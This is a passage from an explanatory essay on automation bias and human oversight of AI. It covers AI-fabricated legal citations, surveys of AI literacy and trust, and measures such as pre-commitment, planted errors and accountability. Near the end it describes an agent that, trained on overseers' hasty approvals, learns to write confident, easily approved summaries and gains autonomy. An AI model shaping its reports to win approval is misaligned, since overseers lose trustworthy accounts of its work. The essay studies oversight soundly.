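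England's Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had to explain two such errors in 2026. The first involved two non-existent cases in an extradition appeal. Rowe reports in *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says* that the CPS accepted the cases had probably come from generative AI, but blamed the reviewing lawyer's failure to check the document. In the second, a senior prosecutor cited a non-existent ruling in a case about the prosecution of a child.

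According to UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court*, the CPS has a strict policy that a person must review AI results. The non-existent ruling probably came from an AI-generated summary in an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have thought of herself as using AI, and so would not have thought of the policy. The CPS responded by reminding staff to cite case law only from reliable legal sources.

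Warnings about one product may not make lawyers careful with another. Vaquill AI found that most American entries involving lawyers don't identify the AI tool, but roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to the legal profession. These products often look up real documents before answering, which may lead lawyers to skip the check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that such systems still gave hallucinated answers 17 to 33 percent of the time.

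Judges' offices make the same mistakes. In October 2026, a US appeals court removed a Mississippi judge whose order contained a non-existent decision and statements from fictitious people from the case. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool and that the judge's court said the draft should never have been issued. By then, American courts had been dealing publicly with fabricated citations for more than three years.

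These cases show that warned professionals do not always check, but not all of them are examples of automation bias. A lawyer who is short of time may doubt a citation and file it anyway, hoping that nobody will look it up, and the risk may seem small to her. Vaquill AI counted 158 entries in which an American lawyer had to pay, with a median of $3,000, and many others ended in a warning. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) suggests that such uneven penalties encourage people to take the risk. Another lesson about hallucinations would not help a lawyer who already expects them and has decided to file anyway.

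UNC Law Library describes a change to one state's court rules that requires anyone submitting a filing to verify that the authorities it cites exist and that the citations are accurate. Like the AI Act's rule that two people must verify a biometric match, the change requires an action that can be checked, regardless of what the lawyer knows about automation bias.

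## Surveys of AI knowledge and trust

Awareness policy often assumes that people who know more about AI trust it less, or at least follow it more selectively. The trials of courses and warnings tested small groups, mostly for a few hours. Surveys reach thousands of people with very different levels of knowledge about AI, so researchers can compare knowledge with trust. A few surveys also include a task to measure whether people follow an AI system's advice.

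### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented all adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only city dwellers. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

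In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished testing and training, and whether the recommendation was right.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1. The score combined knowledge (two quiz questions, on which only 25 people got full marks), familiarity (how much the person had heard about AI from sources such as friends and the news) and experience (programming and using AI applications). They then estimated how often people at each level would switch their answers after advice from the algorithm.

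| Measure | Switching at the lowest level | Switching at the peak | Switching at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Overall AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this curve. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a great deal have learned where it fails, and people in between know enough to think they understand AI but not enough to see its limits. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill or knowledge overestimate how much they have.

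Reliance on AI could also rise and then fall as people learn more about it, even if nobody is overconfident. Learning what AI can do gives people a reason to rely on it more, and learning where it goes wrong gives them a reason to rely on it less. Reliance would rise and then fall if people mostly learned what AI can do first. A researcher who fits a straight line to such data could find that knowledge increases reliance, reduces it or makes no difference, depending on how much the people in the sample know.

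The fall at high background scores is less certain than the table suggests. The published coefficients imply that the 16 percent in the last row is for a score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.9, the same coefficients give about 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no background. They also put the peak at a score of about 0.42, and more than three-quarters of the participants scored below that. In the raw averages, switching peaked much earlier, at around 0.2. If the later peak is right, a little more background went with more reliance for most participants. A short course might then increase beginners' reliance on AI, if learning affects people the way this comparison between them suggests.

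Horowitz and Kahn counted switches to both right and wrong answers, so switching is also not the same as over-reliance. One result suggests that people with more AI background used the advice better. Among participants who did badly during practice and then switched their answers on the algorithm's advice, the share of switches that corrected an error rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased.

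Skill at the task mattered about as much as knowledge of AI. People who misidentified every practice aircraft changed their answers on the algorithm's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who identified them all correctly. This fits the mammogram experiment, in which experienced radiologists followed fewer wrong suggestions.

People with more AI background also reported more trust in AI, contrary to the assumption behind awareness policy. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that more trusting people switched more often, but attitude to AI has a negative coefficient in their regressions on switching, and they don't explain the discrepancy. They also compared two versions of the algorithm, and whether it had finished its testing made much more difference among people with above-average trust in AI than among those with below-average trust, for whom it made little.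 A warning that lowered trust in AI generally might therefore make people less responsive to good evidence about a particular system.

### Cadets who trusted AI and followed fewer errors

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where AI is part of the curriculum. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets knew more about AI, and their average trust in it was slightly higher (0.61 versus 0.59 out of 1).

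Yet the cadets followed far fewer of the AI's errors than the public did. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

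This does not show that the cadets' AI training worked. AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets had also identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is barely above chance. But practice scores did not significantly predict the errors either. The surveys took place three years apart, and cadets differ from other young people in many ways besides what they have learned about AI.

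The cadets may simply have been more reluctant to change their minds. They switched answers about half as often as the public overall, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, which would suggest that the cadets had better judgement. But they count 718 rejections of correct advice by the public in roughly 800 trials where the AI was right. It is very unlikely that people overruled correct advice nine times in ten, so the count probably includes many trials in which a person's first answer already agreed with the AI.

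The cadets' answers also show how much information can be lost when responses to seven statements are averaged into a single trust score. Cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to see many beneficial uses for it, but also more likely to call it dangerous. More members of the public agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed. For an overseer, this opinion about accuracy is probably the most relevant of the seven.

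### Knowing more and wanting it less

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are usually keener to use it. When the researchers asked 301 online respondents to predict the relationship, 64 percent expected the opposite, that people with more knowledge would want to use AI more.

Most of their seven studies compared scores on a multiple-choice test about AI with willingness to use it. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, participants chose between a human and an AI algorithm for five tasks, such as designing a business plan or coming up with a funny story. They rated each choice from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the AI). Each additional correct answer on the 25-question test was associated with a rating 0.10 points lower, so someone with 18 correct answers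 would give a rating about a point lower than someone with 8.

The relationship was much weaker in another study, which asked 1,000 people about AI products and services in general. Each correct answer on a 17-question test went with a drop of only 0.04 points in willingness to use AI, on a 7-point scale. People who knew more about AI were slightly less willing to use it even though they thought it more capable and feared it less. Whether knowledge appeared to increase or reduce trust therefore depended on whether trust was measured by people's views of AI's abilities or by their willingness to use it.

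Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a language model works may be awed when it writes a joke, because they think that takes a sense of humour. People who understand it as pattern matching are less impressed. If they are right, the relationship should weaken or reverse for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, and in a study of 1,006 consumers it reversed. People who knew more about AI were less willing to leave it tasks such as writing an opinion piece, but more willing to leave it tasks such as checking facts and sources.

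These findings suggest that AI literacy may not make overseers warier. Assessing an insurance claim probably seems closer to checking facts than to writing an opinion piece, so the overseers who know most about AI might be the most willing to leave the assessment to the aid. That could be sensible if the aid is good. None of these studies tested whether people followed wrong advice, so they can't show who would have over-relied on the aid.

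Tully and colleagues also measured AI literacy without trying to change it, because they thought it would be hard to change meaningfully in a short time. They suggest that teaching the public about AI may reduce its appeal, but they found only a difference between people who already knew more and people who knew less.

### Confidence in one's own work

People who know about AI may still misjudge how well they are doing with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use ChatGPT on LSAT reasoning questions. Participants scored about three points higher with its help, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. The researchers had promised extra pay for accurate self-assessments, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive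 performance*.

Overestimating one's own score is different from trusting the system, but it could also lead people to check the system's answers less. Someone who is sure she has already spotted the chatbot's mistakes has little reason to look again. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI.

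These results fit poorly with the idea that only beginners are overconfident. Fernandes and colleagues found that people overestimated themselves by similar amounts however well they performed. Under the Dunning-Kruger effect, the weakest performers would overestimate themselves most. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) also questions whether the effect is a good model for overconfidence with AI. Horowitz and Kahn's curve may still describe how often people follow advice, but overconfidence among beginners is a less convincing explanation for it.

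### Trust and training in 47 countries

The largest recent survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It was a project of the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. More than half of respondents were unwilling to trust AI (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*), and fewer than 40 percent had received training in AI (Zawya, *Latest KPMG study reveals dip in AI trust amid rising adoption*).

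These two figures are totals for a whole population, so they don't show whether people distrust AI because nobody has taught them about it, or whether training would make them more careful. Comparing trained and untrained respondents wouldn't settle either question, because people who like AI are probably more likely to sign up for a course on it.

Suppose a company has 400 enthusiasts, who rate their trust in AI at 5.5 out of 7, and 600 sceptics, who rate it at 4. A voluntary course attracts 300 of the enthusiasts and 100 of the sceptics, and lowers each attendee's rating by 0.3. In a survey taken afterwards, trust would average 4.8 among trained staff and 4.25 among the rest, so the course would appear to have increased trust even though it had reduced it. If the company had instead sent the staff who made the most mistakes to the course, useful training might appear to make people worse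 at checking.

People may also report more checking in surveys than they do in practice. They know that they are supposed to check, and a course on AI literacy makes the expected answer even clearer. Or they may be honestly mistaken, like the pilots who remembered confirming signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. If trained staff report more checking than untrained staff, a researcher would need logs of opened files or planted errors to find out whether they do check more.

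Employers also learn little about an overseer's trust in a particular system by asking general questions about AI. Someone may think AI is sinister because of deepfakes or job losses, yet accept everything her claims software recommends because it has been right for two years. Someone else may be excited about AI but know that the program she uses misreads handwritten forms.

### Before and after training

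None of these surveys measured the same people's trust before and after a course in AI literacy, or compared trust before and after the EU's AI literacy duty began to apply in February 2025. The nearest evidence comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), which tested a workshop for students who then used a language model for a science task. Their self-reports about generative AI, including attitudes, confidence and perceived knowledge, shifted only slightly after the workshop, and no single measure changed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The workshop had clearer effects on how the students used the model. Their self-reports predicted neither how they managed their use of it nor how well they did on the task.

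A school relying on questionnaires would have concluded that the workshop achieved almost nothing. However, the students were not overseeing automated systems, and the questionnaire did not ask about trust in a particular system.

Gillespie and colleagues finished their fieldwork just before the literacy duty began, so their survey could serve as a baseline for testing the duty's effect. A repeat survey would need to compare the change in trust inside the EU with the change in similar countries outside it, because AI systems have also improved since then and people have used them more. Asking respondents whether their employer required them to take a course or they chose it themselves would also improve the test.

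## Measures that act on the task or the system

Employers can also try to reduce over-reliance without changing what overseers know or think about AI. In the earlier insurance example, a check was worthwhile if it took less time than the product of three numbers: the system's error rate, the share of errors a check catches, and the time a missed error takes to fix. A notice mainly changes the overseer's estimate of the error rate. Other measures can make a check quicker, make it more likely to find the error, or make a missed error matter more to the person checking.

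Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) searched research from several fields, with a focus on healthcare, and kept 74 of 13,821 papers for their review, *Automation bias*. They list training and user accountability among the factors that reduce automation bias, along with three features of the system: where the advice appears on the screen, whether it comes with an up-to-date confidence level, and whether the system provides information instead of a recommendation. Since the list includes training, the review doesn't support the simple view that design works and training doesn't.

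A newer review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), covers 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, published between January 2015 and April 2025. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations of an AI system's advice often fail to improve decisions, and that getting users to engage actively with the advice is the most promising approach. The experiments measured over-reliance in different ways, so the review can't rank the measures by size of effect. As a rough comparison, telling students about automation bias and instructing them to check every direction cut commission errors by about a third in Skitka's laboratory experiment.

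### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see an answer before judging a case tend to be influenced by it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before they can accept an answer. Participants had to ask for the AI's advice, wait for it, or make their own decision before seeing it, which they could then revise. The researchers compared these designs with two simpler ones, one that added an explanation to the advice and one that added a statement of uncertainty, and with a group that had no AI.

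According to Romeo and Conti, the forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, participants did about as well with these designs as with the simpler ones. The chatbot disclaimer that Bo, Wan and Anderson tested worked less well, because it made people more cautious but no better at judging when to rely on the chatbot.

However, participants found the forcing designs more demanding, and they trusted and preferred the simpler ones. Their ratings were negatively correlated with their performance, so a company that surveyed its staff to choose a design would probably have picked one that let more errors through.

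Deciding before seeing the system's answer mainly raises the share of errors that a check catches, because the overseer can compare that answer with her own. It also requires her to check every claim, although she can avoid this by typing a guess and then replacing it with the system's answer. If she takes the first decision seriously and assessing a claim takes 3 minutes, she spends that time on every claim, however reliable the system is. That would be wasteful for routine claims if the system fails once in 200, but reasonable for the few decisions that do serious harm when they go wrong.

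Later experiments on having people decide before they see the AI's advice found benefits and a new problem. In 2024 Agudo and colleagues found that people who saw an AI's assessment before forming their own were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) compared the two orders in medical diagnosis. Seeing the AI's advice first improved accuracy overall but gave wrong advice more influence. Physicians who decided first sometimes stuck to their own judgement when the AI disagreed, and sometimes trusted the AI too much after it agreed with them. Physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues may have dismissed good advice that contradicted their first impression. They could do even worse if they had to commit to that impression in writing.

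The time people have also affects how much they rely on an AI's suggestion. Cao and colleagues (2023) had people look at a problem, see the AI's suggestion and then decide. The suggestion had more influence when people had less time for the final stage, while a longer first look led them to trust their own judgement. The effect varied by task, and people were better at resisting the AI in spatial reasoning, even when they had to hurry. An employer who adds a box for the overseer's own decision but allows no extra time may therefore gain little.

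### Making a check cheaper

Making a check quicker lowers the error rate above which checking saves time. If the insurance overseer could check a claim in 1 minute instead of 3, that rate would fall from 2.1 percent to about 0.7 percent. A link that opens the right page of the file might make checking quicker, but a prompt to verify would not. This may be why Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) report in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that prompts to verify and other interventions had had little success, even though people who verify more make fewer commission errors.

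The way software presents evidence can also discourage checking. Kupfer and colleagues studied AI-assisted hiring in *Check the box!* (2023), and Romeo and Conti summarise the results. Participants who reviewed the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Dashboards that heavily condensed applicants' data led participants to check less but did not make their decisions worse. Perhaps the summaries were good enough, or the skipped checks would have found little.

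*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations make checking easier only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided and users have a reason to scrutinise the answer. Highlighting a route through a maze would meet the first condition, since a reader can see at once whether the path crosses a wall. Three paragraphs on why a claim looks fraudulent would not, if the reader still has to open the file to check them.

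The experiments in Romeo and Conti's review fit this account fairly well. Complex explanations made people work harder and interfered with their understanding, but very simple ones left them the most vulnerable to wrong advice. Offering several kinds of explanation did not significantly help people detect errors. In a study of radiologists, heatmaps that highlighted suspicious areas of a mammogram improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps tended to encourage overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Explanations of this kind help people find the areas the AI flagged more quickly, but they do little to help people find what it missed.

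In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023), 23 health professionals decided whether to admit ten fictional cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. For the first five patients, they saw a tool's recommendation and a severity score. For the other five, they also saw a chart placing the patient among earlier ones, including some the tool had misjudged, and a bar chart of the features behind the score. The tool's recommendations were based only on the severity of COVID-19, so in each set it wrongly recommended sending home one patient who needed admission for another reason, such as complications of recent chemotherapy.

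The explanations did not significantly change the professionals' trust in the tool, their satisfaction with it or their understanding of it. Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations reduced automation bias but strengthened confirmation bias and over-reliance in a significant number of participants. Neither finding is well established, because each condition contained only one wrong recommendation and everyone saw the patients in the same order. Any difference could come from the explanations, from differences between the two patients concerned, or from having already seen one wrong recommendation. Of the 23 professionals, 22 at least slightly agreed that they wanted to know how uncertain the tool's recommendation was. The tool did not provide this information, which would have helped them judge which patients to reconsider.

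Some measures help people catch more errors in a check rather than finish it faster. In a 2022 experiment by Dikmen and Burns, giving non-experts knowledge about the subject helped them evaluate an AI's output critically and rely less on its wrong predictions. Among 210 nurses and physicians who assessed wounds with an AI aid, those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with false recommendations, although they may also have differed in other ways. If training in the subject, which need not mention automation bias, raised the share of errors the insurance overseer catches from 60 to 90 percent, a 3-minute check would be worthwhile at error rates above about 1.4 percent.

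### Direct answers and later errors

The kind of help a system gives may affect how well people notice its later mistakes. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared a chatbot that gave only instructions, one that gave only the answer, and one that gave both. In his 2026 essay, Spatola reports that formats designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

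Two terms of the checking decision could explain this. A run of good answers lowers a person's estimate of the error rate, as in the counting model. People who only receive answers also get less practice at the task, so they may catch fewer errors when they do look. A reminder of the error rate could help correct the estimate but would not restore lost practice. The essay gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how much detection suffered or how the effect compares with that of a warning.

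The finding is consistent with Goddard and colleagues' point about providing information instead of a recommendation. An insurance aid could list the discrepancies between a claim and the policy and leave the decision to the overseer. That would take her longer than accepting a recommendation, which is a serious drawback for a company that bought the aid to save time. A less time-consuming compromise would be to withhold the recommendation in a random share of cases, which would keep her in practice and produce decisions made without the aid for comparison.

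### Answering for the result

The insurance overseer who loses only 60 of the 240 minutes it takes to fix an error has reason to check only if the error rate is above 8.3 percent. Accountability can lower that threshold by making a missed error matter more to her. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in a flight-simulation study published in 2000. The background to *Check the box!* cites flight-simulation evidence that making people responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions can reduce automation bias.

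A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60 or 80 percent reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters held accountable. This suggests that accountability helps most when the advice is poor.

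The evidence from professionals is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, report that students and pilots who felt accountable verified more and made fewer errors. But when the researchers imposed accountability on pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights, it did not significantly affect the pilots' performance. Pilots are already accountable for their flying, so an experimenter's demand may add little to how accountable they feel. Careful pilots may also be more likely to describe themselves as accountable, which could explain the reported link between felt accountability and fewer errors.

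Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment tested accountability alongside an awareness measure. Informing participants that the AI could make errors increased checking, but emphasising their responsibility, which was meant to motivate them, did not significantly change how thoroughly they checked. Perhaps a sentence about responsibility is too weak when nobody's job depends on it.

How far people rely on a system also depends on what they are held accountable for. Advisers in the Polish employment service were in effect accountable for disagreeing with the algorithm, which gave them a reason to follow it even when they thought it was wrong. If an employer punished staff only for the errors they accepted, their safest course would be to reject anything doubtful, which would harm claimants with good claims.

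Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, written for business leaders, points out that motivating people to stay vigilant costs more as AI errors become rarer. Suppose the insurance company pays the overseer a bonus for each error she catches, and she will check a claim only if the expected bonus covers 3 minutes' pay. When 5 percent of outputs are wrong, the bonus has to be worth 60 minutes' pay. At 0.5 percent, it has to be worth 600 minutes' pay, or 10 hours. Wharton therefore recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people can concentrate on the tasks where the system is weak.

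### Time and workload

An overseer with a long queue may treat a 3-minute check as if it took 6 minutes. The error rate above which checking is worthwhile for her then doubles to about 4.2 percent. Lowering her workload should therefore lead to more checking, and it might also help her notice more when she checks.

The evidence for reducing an overseer's workload is mostly indirect. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one. However, according to Romeo and Conti, a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in single tasks, and linked it more to how hard the automation is to verify than to the number of tasks. If so, removing tasks would help less than making the automation easier to verify. Cao and colleagues' experiment supports giving people more time, but it varied the time allowed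 for one problem, so it can't predict what would happen if an office cut its caseload by a fifth.

Employers may also be wrong to assume that the automated system has already freed the time for checking. In Skitka's experiment on the flying task, students with the aid did not track the target significantly better than students without it, and they reported as much difficulty and effort. The aid raised their overall score, but there was no sign that it gave them spare attention to watch the gauges.

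### Planted errors

Airport X-ray software that inserts fictional threats gives screeners a reason to keep looking for real threats, which they almost never see. The fictional threats give screeners more to find, and telling them whether they caught each one keeps them from mistaking a miss for a success. The effect of a single course fades, but regular fictional threats could avoid this because they continue for as long as the work does.

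An insurance company could likewise plant wrong recommendations. If the aid's real error rate were 0.5 percent, planting two errors in every 100 outputs would raise the rate the overseer sees to about 2.5 percent, just above the point where checking becomes worthwhile (assuming that missing a planted error matters as much to her as missing a real one). But only one output in 200 would contain a real error, and the extra checks would miss some of those, so the company would be paying for more checking than the claims justify. Planted errors make more sense at an airport, where a single missed threat could be catastrophic, or where overseers overestimate a system's reliability.

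Planted errors also create risks. Somebody has to remove every planted error the overseer misses, or a claimant will lose money because of a test. Overseers may learn to recognise the planted cases, and they may resent being tested. Like the training in the Berlin experiments, planted cases probably have to cover each important type of failure, so an aid that sometimes recommends the wrong payment and sometimes fails to flag a suspicious claim would need planted cases of both kinds.

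### Overseers of AI agents

AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task with little human direction, make checking harder still. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who supervise agents have to approve requests, follow a long plan and absorb records that appear faster than anyone can read. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. They also argue that using AI for a long time erodes the skills needed to oversee it.

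Their position paper does not test its proposals, but it draws on earlier experiments, including Buçinca's. Several of the proposals affect the same factors as the measures above.

| Proposal | How it works | Main term it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-commitment | The overseer records her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Share of errors caught |
| Batch review | The agent finishes a unit of work and displays all the changes together | Cost of a check |
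| Automated pre-checks | Software verifies whatever doesn't need human judgement | Cost of a check |
| Canaries | The organisation plants known errors, and a miss can lead to a break or retraining | Perceived error rate |
| Breaks and rotation | Overseers stop or change tasks before they tire | Share of errors caught |
| Skill maintenance | Overseers regularly do the task without AI | Share of errors caught |
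| Incentive alignment | The organisation drops output targets that discourage scrutiny and rewards careful review | Overseer's share of the loss |

Some of these measures conflict. Batch review spares the overseer constant interruptions, but she sees the agent's actions only after it has taken them. That is acceptable for a draft report but not for a payment or a deleted database. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes human decisions at set points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It acknowledges that nobody can approve every action, and proposes relaxing the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable.

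Giving an agent more autonomy as it builds a record of reliability is sensible if the record is sound. Mitchell and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it is. A tired overseer approves work quickly, and those approvals count as successes. Developers who train the agent on them may teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. The agent could then gain autonomy because its overseer had stopped checking its work. Audits that compare an agent's account of its work with the raw log would provide better evidence of reliability than approvals do.

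Mitchell and colleagues also want organisations to monitor the overseers, for example by tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may change how they work to score well on the measure. An overseer who knows her employer times her reviews can leave a file open while she does something else.

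Existing research is unlikely to provide precise estimates of what these measures would achieve. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on oversight as either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, with little on how people oversee AI at work.

### Training alongside other measures

Awareness training can still be useful. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, uses Tesla drivers to illustrate what happens when people misjudge a system's abilities, and recommends qualification standards for what users must understand. It also notes that interfaces can mislead even trained pilots. Mitchell and colleagues' proposals include training people to read AI output critically and to notice when their own attention is failing. Spatola wants training to address how people make decisions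 as well as how to operate the tool.

The experimental support is uneven. In the hiring experiment, information about possible errors increased checking. In the radiology study with heatmaps, giving radiologists positive or negative information about AI beforehand made no significant difference overall. In another experiment, feedback on how well people's trust matched the system's reliability did not help. Nourani and colleagues found in 2022 that people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors with it than people who saw its strengths first, but underestimated what it could do. A course that opens with failures could also lead people to underestimate the system, so it should include cases that the system gets right.

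Training may also help people accept the other measures. Buçinca's participants disliked the designs that most reduced their overreliance, and staff who don't know why the software hides its answer for a minute are likely to try to bypass the delay. A short explanation of anchoring might make the delay more tolerable, though the experiment did not test one. Overseers also need to know enough about a system to use its good advice, and a forced delay cannot teach them that.

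The strongest argument for combining measures is that two measures can work together even when neither works alone. The late warning raised the insurance overseer's estimate of the error rate from 0.5 to 1.4 percent, which was too little to make a 3-minute check worthwhile. A 1-minute check is worthwhile above 0.7 percent, so she would do it with the warning but not without it. An employer who had paid for the warning and seen no effect could make it effective by making the files quicker to open.
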